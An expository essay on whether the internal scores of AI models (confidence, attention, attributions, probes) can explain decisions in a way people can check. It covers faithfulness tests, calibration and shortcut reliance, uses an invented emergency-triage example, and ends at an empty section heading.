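# Can a model's internal scores explain its decisions in a way people can check?

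## What is a score, and what would make it an explanation?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to make the decisions of AI systems understandable to people. Much of what it produces is numerical. A system that sorts, ranks or flags something often returns a number with its decision, labeled, for example, "confidence", "importance" or "deception". Some of these numbers arise inside the model while it processes an input, and software computes others afterwards from the model's internals or output probabilities. Both kinds are model-internal quantities. A model-internal quantity becomes a score when someone reports it to a person, usually with a label.

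*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) audited a new family of language models that answer multiple-choice questions with probabilities and write no text. In one emergency triage request, the model must judge how urgent the case is for an invented patient, a 58-year-old man with sudden chest pressure spreading to his left arm, a blood pressure of 68/40, cold and clammy skin, and a very worried family. The smallest of the five models returned "immediate", with probabilities of 0.896 for immediate, 0.061 for urgent and 0.043 for non-urgent, and a confidence of 0.632.

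The last number is calculated from the three probabilities by a fixed formula and measures only how concentrated they are. A nurse could easily misread it as a 63 percent chance that the model is right. The nurse also can't tell from the reply what in the note led to the answer. The reply could look the same whether the deciding factor was the blood pressure, the chest pain or the worried family.

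### How an input becomes a probability

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers (a vector) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines its incoming numbers using weights fixed during training and applies a simple nonlinear function. The resulting vector is the layer's activation for that input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers also contain an attention step. For each token, this step computes attention weights that add up to one and uses them to blend in information from other tokens. Unlike the trained weights, attention weights change with each input.

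An activation can hold thousands of unlabelled numbers, and ordinary training doesn't require any one of them to match a concept a person would recognise.

At the end of the chain, the model turns its final activation into one number per possible answer, called a logit. Logits can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts them to probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the logits for the three triage categories were 3.04, 0.35 and 0. The powers are about 20.9, 1.42 and 1, and dividing each by their total of about 23.3 gives the example's probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, since they depend only on the differences between logits.

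This conversion shrinks differences between probabilities near 0 and 1, which can mislead anyone who reads scores. Delaunay describes a note with two alarming signs that make each other redundant. Deleting one might cut the log-odds of "immediate" (the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*)) from 4.5 to 2.8, a large drop. But the probability would fall only from 0.989 to 0.943, so someone watching it would conclude that the deleted sign hardly mattered.

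### Where the common scores come from

The scores that people meet most often come from different points along this chain, or from outside it.

| Score | Where it comes from | Relation to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Output probability | The softmax step at the end of the model | On the path: the system picks its answer from it |
| Attention weight | The attention step inside a layer | On the path: later layers use the blend it produces |
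| Attribution | Repeated runs on altered inputs, or the gradient of the output | Derived from the output |
| Probe reading | A small separate classifier applied to an activation | Beside the path: the model would answer the same without it |
| Feature activation | A second network that rebuilds an activation from a few active parts | Beside the path, unless a researcher feeds the rebuilt activation back in |

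The triage model's confidence of 0.632 belongs with the derived scores, since software computes it from the output probabilities after the model has finished.

An attribution assigns a number to each part of the input, meant to measure how much that part contributed to the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists the main ways to calculate one. A program can delete or mask a word and measure how the output changes. It can compute a gradient, the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in the input. It can fit a simple model to the network's behaviour around one input, or average a word's effect over many combinations of the other words (the Shapley method). Researchers have also used attention weights as attributions. In another of Delaunay's invented cases, a patient has been seizing for over five minutes. Deleting the word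 "seizing" lowered the model's probability that the patient needs immediate care by 0.20, and deleting the "40" from the blood pressure lowered it by 0.05.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a concept from a model's activations, using examples from inputs with and without the concept. How well it predicts the concept is the concept's decodability. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) restates a standing objection to such results, that a high score may reflect the probe and not the activations it reads. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require a concept chosen in advance. It is a network that learns to rebuild activations from a small number of active parts, called features. Researchers then name each feature, often after inspecting the inputs that activate it most.

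Taking part in the computation doesn't by itself make a score an explanation of the answer. Every attention weight takes part, but a large one may carry information that makes no difference to the final answer. A score that takes no part can still be informative without being a reason for the answer, just as a thermometer measures a room's temperature without heating the room.

### Faithful and plausible

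*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separated two qualities that researchers had often treated as one. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that led the model to its prediction.

An explanation can be faithful to a model without convincing people, and vice versa. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) gives two extreme examples. A copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but convince nobody. If a developer instead asked people which words they would rely on and presented their answer as the model's reasons, everyone would find the explanation sensible, even though it had no connection to the model.

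An explanation is most dangerous to the person receiving it when it is plausible but unfaithful, meaning that it is convincing but doesn't reflect the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. If it doesn't, its persuasiveness makes matters worse. An odd-looking explanation at least gives people a reason to ask questions, but its oddness is hard to interpret. Lyu and colleagues describe an explanation of a model's classification of a film review that highlights "the" and "a" and ignores "awesome". The explanation may be unfaithful, or the model may really be relying on "the" and "a".

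Showing that an explanation helps people doesn't establish that it accurately describes what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and make better decisions, even though every highlight misrepresents what the model used.

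Faithfulness still has no agreed formal definition, and the tests for it are disputed enough to need separate treatment. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any explanation can be completely faithful, because an explanation approximates a process and so loses information. They argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree, and that an explanation may be faithful enough for one task or region of inputs but not for others. That seems right, so anyone who presents a score as a reason should be able to say which cases it holds for.

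### Why a bare number explains nothing yet

An explanation can be unfaithful only if it includes a claim about the model that could be false. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argued that much work in the field doesn't meet this requirement. Their main example is the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image said to matter to a network's decision. They cite an experiment in which researchers reset all of a network's weights to random values, erasing everything it had learned, and found that many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps as before. An edge detector, which uses no trained network, often produced similar maps. The maps had looked right because edges also stand out to people. Researchers could discover this only by turning the claim "this map shows what the network relied on" into a prediction that the map should change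 if the network changes.

Leavitt and Morcos accept a role for intuition, and a picture is useful if it prompts a good hypothesis. But the picture can't replace a test of that hypothesis. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) adds that a falsifiable claim about the source of a model's error needs clear criteria for success and failure.

A bare number explains nothing until someone says what it means, because until then no evidence can count against it. A saliency map at least marks parts of the input. If 0.632 means that the model is right in about 63 of every 100 cases with that number, it is a claim about calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and the share of cases in which the model is right. A record of outcomes could refute that claim. If 0.632 means that the three probabilities are concentrated to a certain degree, a reader could check it with a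 calculator. If it is meant as the weight the model gave to the blood pressure, a reader could test it by changing the blood pressure and running the model again.

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes a similar demand of research that uses language models to explain human choices. Wang argues that an account that does not specify its target gives evaluators no definite claim to assess. Researchers can also broaden such an account after the fact. If it mentions several causes, they can claim success for whichever one later fits the data. A score with a vague label can be reinterpreted in the same way.

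### Four questions to ask of any score

Once someone has said what a score means, four things remain to check:

1. Did the software compute the number as stated?
2. Does the number measure what its label names?
3. Did the decision depend on what the score names?
4. Can the person who receives the score check any of this?

The computation is the easiest part of a score to verify, but it is easy to read too much into a successful check. *MARS* (2026) describes a malware analysis tool in which a language model makes claims about a program, each with a category and a severity, and a fixed rule outside the model turns those claims into a score. An auditor who keeps the claims can recompute the same score every time. The paper states that this does not show that the claims are correct or how the model arrived at them. A second run of the model may also produce different claims.

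Labels are harder to verify, because a score can pass every ordinary accuracy test and still measure the wrong thing. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) proves this with two lines of algebra. For example, a score meant to show whether a restaurant reviewer liked the service could be 1 for good service and 0 for bad. A second version could add half a point whenever the reviewer liked the food. Reviews with good service would still score at least 1 and those with bad service at most 0.5, so both versions separate the two groups perfectly. But the second score also changes when only the reviewer's opinion of the food changes. Psychologists use the term "construct validity" for whether a score measures what it is meant to measure, and accuracy figures alone cannot establish it.

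Even a truthful record of a model's computation can mislead through its label. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines a two-part design in which one component selects some words of a text and another decides from those words alone. Researchers had counted the selected words as a faithful explanation because of how the system was built. But the selector could make the decision itself and signal it through the positions of the words it highlights. On a set of news articles with four topics, Jacovi and Goldberg predicted such systems' decisions from the highlighted positions alone in 35 to 42 percent of cases, against 25 percent for guessing. They note that this does not prove the deciding component used the signal, but it does show that the design does not rule this out. A reader of the highlights would naturally assume that the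 decision was based on the words themselves.

When people ask why a model made a decision, they usually want to know what the decision depended on. Lyu and colleagues warn that a model may not use everything it encodes, and cite experiments in which language models encoded the tense and number of words although neither was relevant to the task. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) distinguishes association from dependence in models that scan workers' activity records. A feature may be more active on days with incidents, but the model depends on it only if changing it changes the predictions. Deliberately changing an input or an activation in this way is called an intervention. Under the paper's criteria, an explanation is supported only if the dependence is also specific to the behaviour in question and survives comparison with controls.

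Readers can misinterpret verbal descriptions of a model's state in the same way as numbers. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), such descriptions usually identify the active state correctly, and readers then take them for the reason the model acted. A decision can also depend on things that no score measures. When Delaunay put a yes-or-no question about immediate care in the same request as the three-way triage question, the smallest model's yes-or-no answer differed from the one it gave when asked that question alone in 8 percent of 300 invented cases.

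An explanation is human-verifiable if a person can test its claims, and could find them false, with the access they have. A hospital engineer who can send requests to the triage model can delete the sentence about the family and see what happens to the probability. On the faster models, Delaunay computed an attribution from up to 512 altered copies of a note in 1.3 to 3.2 seconds. Testing a probe reading requires access to the activations, which a commercial service may not provide. The patient typically can't send requests or see the activations, and so has to take the score on trust.

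None of these checks would show that the man with chest pressure needs immediate care, because showing that a decision is right takes different evidence. Delaunay found that the smallest model chose the correct category in 63.7 percent of the 300 triage cases, and that its errors came from moving urgent patients up to "immediate". Measuring this required a correct answer for every case, but no knowledge of the model's insides. Testing an explanation requires interventions rather than correct answers, and Jacovi and Goldberg insist that a method must explain wrong predictions just as well as right ones. Suppose the worried family, and not the blood pressure of 68/40, had tipped the model towards "immediate". The decision would still be right for this patient, but the model might wrongly choose "immediate" for the next patient with a worried family and a normal blood pressure.

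## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is faithful?

Usually nobody knows the true explanation of a model's decision, so a proposed explanation can't be compared with it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues pointed out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that anyone who already knew which inputs mattered to a model would not need to estimate their importance. Even a copy of the model's weights doesn't show whether the blood pressure or the worried family tipped the triage model towards "immediate".

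Researchers often compare explanations with the words that people mark as supporting an answer, which measures plausibility. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven sets of texts in which people had highlighted the evidence for the right answer. On film reviews, word scores computed from the gradient agreed better with the human highlights (0.385, where 1 is perfect agreement) than scores from LIME (0.280), a method that fits a simple model around one input. But deleting LIME's top-ranked words lowered the classifier's confidence more than deleting those ranked highest by the gradient.

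Researchers test faithfulness indirectly. They predict how the model's output should respond to a change in the input if the explanation is accurate, then make the change and check whether the output matches. Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed the tests in use in 2020 and found that the field's working definition of faithfulness came from the assumptions behind those tests. DeYoung and colleagues, who proposed two of the most common tests, say that how best to measure faithfulness is an open question.

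### Three tests and the claims they check

Both tests from DeYoung and colleagues apply to a rationale *r*, a selection of words that supposedly supports the model's answer. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability the model assigns to its predicted answer given the full text *x*.

- comprehensiveness = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*x* without *r*)
- sufficiency = *m*(*x*) − *m*(*r* alone)

Comprehensiveness tests whether the prediction depended on the words in the rationale. A high value is evidence that it did, and a negative value means that the model became more confident without them. Sufficiency tests whether those words alone are enough for the prediction. A low value is better, because it means that removing the rest of the text hardly reduced the model's confidence.

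Many methods score every word without selecting any. DeYoung and colleagues turn these scores into a rationale by taking the highest-scoring words, as many as people marked on average in that set of texts. They also average the results over five cut-offs, from the top 1 percent of words to the top 50 percent. Either way, only the words' ranking matters, so scores of 0.20 for "seizing" and 0.05 for "40" would give the same result as 0.90 and 0.01.

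Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, does use the values:

- infidelity = the average of (*I* · *φ* − [*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)])²

Here *f* is the model's output, *φ* is the list of attributions, and *I* is the amount taken away from each part of the input. The product *I* · *φ* multiplies each amount by its attribution and adds up the results to give the predicted change in output. The term in square brackets is the actual change. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two over many choices of *I*, so lower is better.

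Yeh and colleagues proved that several popular explanation methods each get the lowest possible infidelity under a different choice of input changes. If the tester makes tiny changes to one input at a time, the best explanation is the gradient. If the tester removes one input at a time, it is the list of drops in the model's output from each deletion. If the tester removes random groups of inputs, chosen with a certain weighting, it is the Shapley values.

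### How two tests can reverse a ranking

Suppose a triage model looks for three findings, A, B and C, in a patient's note. It gives "immediate" a score of 0.9 if B and C are both present. Otherwise the score is 0.6 if A is present and 0.3 if it isn't. One note contains all three findings, so the score is 0.9. One explanation of that score names A and another names B.

| Explanation | Score with only this finding | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without this finding | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
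|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

A is the better explanation by sufficiency and B is the better one by comprehensiveness, and both calculations are correct. A supports "immediate" on its own and B does not, but removing A leaves this patient's score unchanged, while removing B lowers it by 0.3.

Infidelity alone can't determine which explanation is faithful, because the attributions that score best depend on how the tester removes findings. If the tester removes one finding at a time, the best attributions are 0 for A and 0.3 each for B and C. If the tester removes groups of findings, using the weights that lead to Shapley values, the best attributions are 0.2 for each finding. A now appears as important as B and C, although the model hasn't changed.

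*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives a larger example, with four features and three competing attributions. Each of the three tests ranks a different attribution first. In this example, adding a feature never lowers the score, so the disagreement between the tests doesn't depend on an erratic model.

### The choices inside a test

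Shanklin and colleagues describe a faithfulness test as having three parts. The comparisons are the altered inputs that the tester compares with the original. The assessment rule sets which changes in the score count in the explanation's favour. The aggregation rule combines the results into one number. They rewrote eight published tests in this form, and each rewritten test ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Six of the eight appear here.

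| Test | Comparisons | What counts in the explanation's favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | A fall in the score | Mean (one comparison) |
| Area over the perturbation curve | The input after altering more and more of the top-ranked parts | A fall in the score | Mean |
| Prediction gap on important features | The input with random noise on the top-ranked parts | Any change in the score, up or down | Mean |
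| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | No fall in the score | Mean (one comparison) |
| Infidelity | Inputs with a chosen kind of change | A small gap between predicted and observed change | Mean |
| Faithfulness correlation | The input with random groups of features replaced | Larger falls where the attributions add up to more | Correlation |

Small differences in this table can change whether an explanation is judged faithful. Suppose an explanation highlights a phrase that lowers the score for "immediate", so deleting it raises the score. Comprehensiveness counts that rise against the explanation, while the prediction gap counts it in the explanation's favour.

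According to Shanklin and colleagues, faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, so testing it requires a definite claim. A highlighted phrase is ambiguous because it could mean that the model needed the phrase to reach its decision, or that the phrase was enough. The tester has to choose a reading and justify it from the setting in which people will use the explanation. The justification can come from the form of the explanation, disclosure rules, or the purpose of disclosure. For a notice explaining why a bank refused someone credit, for example, they favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified.

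The same reasoning applies to the triage model. A nurse who reads only the highlighted words in a note needs them to be sufficient. An engineer checking whether the sentence about the family affects decisions needs to know what happens without it. Sun also doubts that one metric can serve every task and every form of explanation.

### Different questions or bad measurements?

Shanklin and colleagues argue that these tests disagree because they define different quantities, not because faithfulness is one property that some of them measure badly. They cite a comparison of such metrics by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which concluded that some are too unreliable for real use, but reply that imperfect measurements of one quantity would differ only by their errors. The example with A, B and C supports their argument because every number in it is exact, so better measurement couldn't make sufficiency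 and comprehensiveness agree.

But the argument proves less than it may seem to, because the framework admits only tests that use the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. Those tests were bound to share a standard of accuracy, and some people would apply a different one. A programmer could write the triage rule to check for B and C first and ignore A if it finds them. Another version could check for A first, set the score to 0.6 on finding it, and then raise the score to 0.9 on finding B and C. The two programs return the same score for every note, so no test of this kind can tell them apart. Someone who thinks faithfulness is about the computation itself would say that A played a part in only one of them. Shanklin and colleagues recognise this as a rival understanding of faithfulness, but their account doesn't cover it.

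A number can be exactly defined and still be poor evidence. Yeh and colleagues also define a measure of stability, the largest change in an explanation when the input changes slightly. An explanation that is the same for every input gets a perfect result on this measure, but they call it vacuous.

The two readings apply to different cases. The disagreement is real and calls for a choice when two tests check different claims, but the complaint about bad measurement is right when a test checks a sensible claim with a faulty procedure. Shanklin and colleagues allow that some choices, such as what to replace a removed feature with, could belong to either case. The choice of replacement has caused the most trouble in practice.

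### When deletion breaks the input

A classifier trained on whole film reviews may have had no training examples with a fifth of the words missing. If its confidence falls after a deletion, the deleted words may have mattered, or the classifier may work poorly on incomplete text. This problem especially affects sufficiency tests, which can leave the model with only a handful of disconnected words.

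Hooker and colleagues measured how large the effect can be. They took a network that correctly classified 76.68 percent of the photographs in a large standard collection, and replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each photograph with a constant colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. A new network of the same design, trained on photographs damaged in the same way, reached 63.53 percent. Most of the information needed to classify the photographs had therefore survived, and the first network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

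Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". The tester uses an attribution method to rank the pixels in every training and test image, then replaces the top-ranked share with a constant. The tester then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures its accuracy. If the method found the pixels that carry the information, accuracy should fall sharply. They trained five networks for each method and each share of removed pixels, and compared the results with those for randomly chosen pixels. Three basic gradient-based methods did no better than random choice, while two methods that combine many noisy estimates did far better.

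They also tried ROAR on an artificial problem with a known answer, in which only 4 of 16 features carried information. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed useless features, so the worst ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 useless features and began removing the informative ones.

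Retraining creates a different problem, because the new network isn't the one whose decisions need explaining. Suppose two parts of an image carry the same information and the original network used only one. A faithful attribution would point to that part, but after its removal the new network could learn from the other, and accuracy wouldn't fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest removing pixels in stages, since accuracy should drop suddenly when the last copy of the information is removed. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that the new network can also learn from the positions of the missing pixels, a clue the original never had.

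*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) raises a more basic doubt with an example of two coin flips. The correct label is the result of coin A, and coin B is irrelevant. One attribution method gives the top rank to whichever coin the model relies on. Another always gives it to coin A, so it reveals nothing about the model. The second method still gets the better ROAR result, because removing coin A always destroys the information about the label.

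They found a similar effect in photographs. Blurring an attribution map can't add information about the model, because the blur uses only the map. Yet a standard blur improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 under a later variant of the benchmark designed to remove some of its distortions. Many of the differences were small, and one method showed no clear pattern. The blur probably helped because blurred maps remove whole patches. On a set of bird photographs, a retrained network had 71 percent accuracy after half of the pixels were removed at random, but only 28 percent after a single random rectangle of the same size was removed. Neither choice of pixels involved the model. ROAR therefore measures, at least in part, how well a method destroys the information in a picture, which can differ from how well it identifies the information the original network used.

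### Models trained to accept missing words

In *How Do We Explain AI and Ensure the Explanation Is True?*, Madsen rejects both testing the original model and retraining it for the test, because the original wasn't trained to handle missing words and the retrained version is never deployed. Madsen instead proposes training one model to handle missing words from the start, then deploying and testing that same model.

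Training needs only a small change. For half of the training texts, the developer replaces a random share of the words in each, from none to all, with a placeholder. The model learns to classify both complete and incomplete texts. Madsen calls the result a faithfulness measurable model because anyone who can run it can hide the supposedly important words and compare the effect with that of hiding random ones.

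Madsen checked the method on 16 text datasets. Accuracy on complete texts didn't fall. When every word was hidden, the models did as well as always guessing the most common answer, which is the best possible with no information. There is no known right level of accuracy when only some words are hidden, so Madsen ran a statistical test of whether the model's activations stayed within their usual range. The specially trained models always passed, and ordinary ones failed on most of the datasets.

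Explanations also scored better on these models. On a scale where 0 is no better than random and 100 percent is the theoretical best, one gradient-based method often scored two to five times as high as it had in tests with retraining. Because each test takes little computation, a program can search for the order of words that scores best. On artificial problems, these explanations came close to the theoretical best.

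The approach requires control over training, so an outside auditor can't apply it to a finished commercial model. The search also optimises the test result, which makes that result weaker as independent evidence. It selects the explanation that best identifies which words the model's output depends on when other words are hidden. Even a near-perfect result doesn't support a different claim, such as which words would be enough on their own to produce the output.

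### Testing the tests

Researchers can evaluate a faithfulness test if they know the right answer in advance, as Hooker and colleagues did with their 16 features. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) did the same for explanations in words by changing what a language model treats as true. One version of a model treats the singer Rihanna as a researcher, and another treats her as a lawyer. Both answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons, so the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful only to the first version. In the main experiments, they produced each version by adding the false fact to the model's instructions, and they supplied the explanations themselves.

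Given a faithful and an unfaithful explanation, a good test should score the faithful one higher. A test's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does this, and random guessing would give 0.50. Zaman and Srivastava examined seven tests on four tasks, using two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. None of the tests was significantly better than chance on every task with both models. The most reliable one rewords the model's reasoning and checks whether the answer stays the same. It was significantly better than chance in 5 of 8 measurements, but its diagnosticity ranged only from 0.509 to 0.609. On questions that required several steps of reasoning, no test was significantly better than chance.

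Results for the same test could also differ sharply between models. One test replaces the reasoning with dots and checks how much the answer changes. On simple factual questions, it scored 0.824 with one model and 0.280 with the other. A developer who trusted the test after validating it on the first model would have been badly misled on the second. Zaman and Srivastava also tried four tests on larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters, and found no consistent improvement.

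Two tests scored between 0 and 0.077 throughout, including one based on simulatability, which measures how much an explanation helps someone predict the model's answer. Both tests return coarse verdicts, so they often give the two explanations the same result, and the formula for diagnosticity counts a tie as a failure. The low scores therefore mostly reflect failures to distinguish the explanations rather than wrong choices between them. When Zaman and Srivastava switched the test with the dots from a yes-or-no verdict to a measured change in the model's output, its diagnosticity on factual questions with the first model rose from 0.008 to 0.824.

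Their method also depends on the model having accepted the false fact. They checked this by measuring whether each version of a model assigned a higher probability to its own faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It almost always did on the factual questions, but it did so less than half the time on a task with analogies between capital cities, probably because the false facts conflicted with very familiar ones. That task also produced the study's highest diagnosticity, 0.939, even though its "faithful" labels are the least certain. Other researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it, so they also know part of the answer in advance.

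These experiments concern explanations in words, so they don't show how well comprehensiveness or infidelity would perform. They do show that a test with a sensible rationale can still fail to identify a faithful explanation. Shanklin and colleagues point out that even a test that passed would only be shown to measure something reliably, and that may not be what the user needs to know.

A faithfulness metric is therefore a score like any other, and its label explains as little as the triage model's "confidence" did. On the film reviews, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187. Deleting the words LIME ranked highest lowered the classifier's probability for its own answer by 0.187, averaged over the reviews and the five cut-offs, which is different from the explanations being 18.7 percent faithful. The figure is informative mainly because randomly ranked words scored 0.058. On reports of medical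 trials, where DeYoung and colleagues had to use a different and much less accurate classifier, LIME scored 0.006 and random ranking −0.001. The difference between 0.187 and 0.006 doesn't by itself show that LIME was less faithful on the trial reports, because the texts and the classifier had changed as well.

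## Does a confidence score say why the model decided?

Developers calculate "confidence" in several ways. Some use the probabilities a model gives to its possible answers, and others use the probabilities of the words it writes. A language model can also write down a figure when someone asks how sure it is.

For a model that chooses from a fixed list, the simplest measure is the highest probability on the list. Delaunay found that the field labelled "confidence" in five such models holds something else. In the four smaller models it comes from the entropy *H*, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the options. In the largest model it is a normalized margin, which measures how far the top probability lies above pure guessing. With *K* options:

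- *H* = −(the sum of *p* × ln *p* over all options)
- entropy confidence = 1 − *H* / ln *K*
- margin confidence = (max *p* − 1/*K*) / (1 − 1/*K*)

Both formulas give 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when a single option has all the probability. For the man with chest pressure, the model gave the three options probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043. The entropy *H* of these probabilities is 0.098 + 0.171 + 0.135 = 0.404, and ln 3 is 1.099, so the entropy formula gives 1 − 0.404 / 1.099 = 0.632, which is the score the model returned. The margin formula gives (0.896 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.844.

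The same output therefore has two confidence scores. A hospital that sends every case below 0.7 to a doctor would send this one under the entropy formula but not under the margin formula. Only the entropy score depends on how the remaining 0.104 is divided among the other labels. If "urgent" had received all of it, the entropy confidence would have been 0.696, while the margin confidence would have stayed at 0.844.

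Neither number is an accuracy rate, but the software follows its formula. In 600 predictions from the four smaller models, Delaunay found that the returned value differed from the entropy formula's result by no more than rounding error.

### What calibration measures

Checking calibration requires a record of outcomes. Suppose a triage model makes 100 decisions. In 60 of them its top probability is 0.9, and 48 of those (80 percent) are right. In the other 40 its top probability is 0.6, and 26 of those (65 percent) are right.

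Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the usual summary. It groups predictions with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

- ECE = 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.60| = 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08

A perfectly calibrated score has an ECE of 0, but it can still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. This model is right in 74 of its 100 decisions, so if it gave every answer a score of 0.74, its ECE would be 0. Researchers therefore also measure ranking with AUROC, the probability that a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5.

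Delaunay's audit, a single-author preprint, applied these measures to five open-weight decision models with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. The main tests used three sets of 300 cases each. In the first, the model reads two ordinary sentences and judges whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. The second set contains sentence pairs designed to trap models that rely on shared words, and the third contains the invented triage notes. Delaunay ran the largest model on half of each set and calculated ECE for all the models from the top probability, not from the "confidence" field.

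| Model (parameters) | Ordinary pairs: accuracy, ECE | Trap pairs: accuracy, ECE | Triage: accuracy, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tev1 (0.8 billion) | 86.3%, 0.037 | 66.3%, 0.213 | 63.7%, 0.151 |
| Tev1 (4 billion) | 93.3%, 0.029 | 93.3%, 0.030 | 98.0%, 0.108 |
| Nimble (9 billion) | 93.7%, 0.024 | 89.3%, 0.087 | 99.7%, 0.090 |
| Clef-Flash (9 billion) | 88.3%, 0.069 | 92.3%, 0.075 | 97.3%, 0.098 |
| Clef (27 billion) | 92.7%, 0.049 | 94.0%, 0.032 | 100%, 0.091 |

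The largest model made no mistakes on the triage notes, but it was underconfident. Its top probability averaged only about 0.91, which gave it an ECE of 0.091. The smallest model had a much lower ECE on ordinary pairs, even though it was wrong about one time in seven. A low ECE means that a model's scores match its error rate, whatever that rate is.

### When a second question changes the answer

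Tutorials for these models encourage developers to save time by putting several questions in one request. On the smallest model, adding the multiple-choice question changed 11.7 percent of the yes-or-no answers across all 900 cases, and 22.4 percent in a run on 450 of them. On the 4-billion-parameter model from the same company, it changed 0.1 to 0.2 percent. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since adding the question changed 16.9 percent of the largest model's yes-or-no answers.

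These models read a request in order, so an earlier question can affect the answer to a later one. When Delaunay put the yes-or-no question first, the share of answers that changed on the smallest model fell from 22.4 to 0.9 percent. It was also 0.9 percent when the companion question asked whether the text was in English, so the extra length of the request wasn't the main cause. The answers changed because the model had just read a related question about the same case, and the returned confidence doesn't show that.

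The two figures for the smallest model are hard to reconcile. About 101 answers changed in the run on 450 cases and about 105 in the run on 900, so nearly all the changes would have to fall in one half of the cases. A difference in set-up may explain this. Until someone repeats the test, we can be more confident that the effect exists than about its exact size.

### The same probability for different reasons

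Suppose a hospital has two triage models. Model A gives "immediate" a probability of 0.9 when the blood pressure is very low and 0.1 otherwise. Model B gives it 0.9 when the note mentions a worried family and 0.1 otherwise. In the hospital's records, 90 percent of patients with very low blood pressure needed immediate care, as did 10 percent of the rest. The percentages were the same for patients with and without a worried family in the note, because staff mention the family mainly in the worst cases.

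Both models are perfectly calibrated, and both return 0.9 for a patient with very low blood pressure and a worried family. Comparing their scores with the hospital's outcomes could not show that one of them uses a shortcut, a cue that predicts the answer in the available data but isn't a sound basis for it. If the hospital then told staff to record every family's mood, model B would still return 0.9 for patients with a worried family, even though most of them might now be in no danger. An intervention, such as deleting the sentence about the family, would have revealed the shortcut earlier.

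Delaunay's trap pairs show a real model in this position. "The nurse near the patient slept" doesn't imply "The patient slept", although the second sentence appears word for word inside the first. The smallest model often answered that it does. On the trap pairs, its top probability averaged 0.876, but only 66.3 percent of its answers were right. Its good calibration on ordinary pairs did not reveal this overconfidence.

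Developers can make a model's confidence scores more accurate without changing how it decides. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a constant, chosen so that the probabilities match how often the model is right on cases with known answers. It cut the smallest model's ECE on the trap pairs from 0.213 to 0.042. The model still relied on the same shared words, but its scores now better reflected how often this fails.

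Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, looked for the same pattern in five older language models, including BERT and RoBERTa, on eight text classification tasks. They counted a prediction as shortcut-driven when the words with the highest attributions were also among those most strongly associated with the predicted label in the data. On news articles sorted by topic, all five models had an ECE of about 0.01, and 92 to 97 percent of their predictions were shortcut-driven by this definition. The words "President" and "Minister", for example, were associated with the world news label.

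Bihani and Rayz conclude that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but their results support this less firmly than they suggest. BERT had the most shortcuts on both a test of grammatical judgement and a set of questions sorted by type, but its ECE was the lowest on the first and by far the highest on the second. Their definition of a shortcut is also broad. It includes the word "awesome" in a positive review, where the word is a good reason for the model's decision. Still, the news results show that a model can have a very low ECE while relying heavily on a few telltale words.

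### Confidence in models that write their answers

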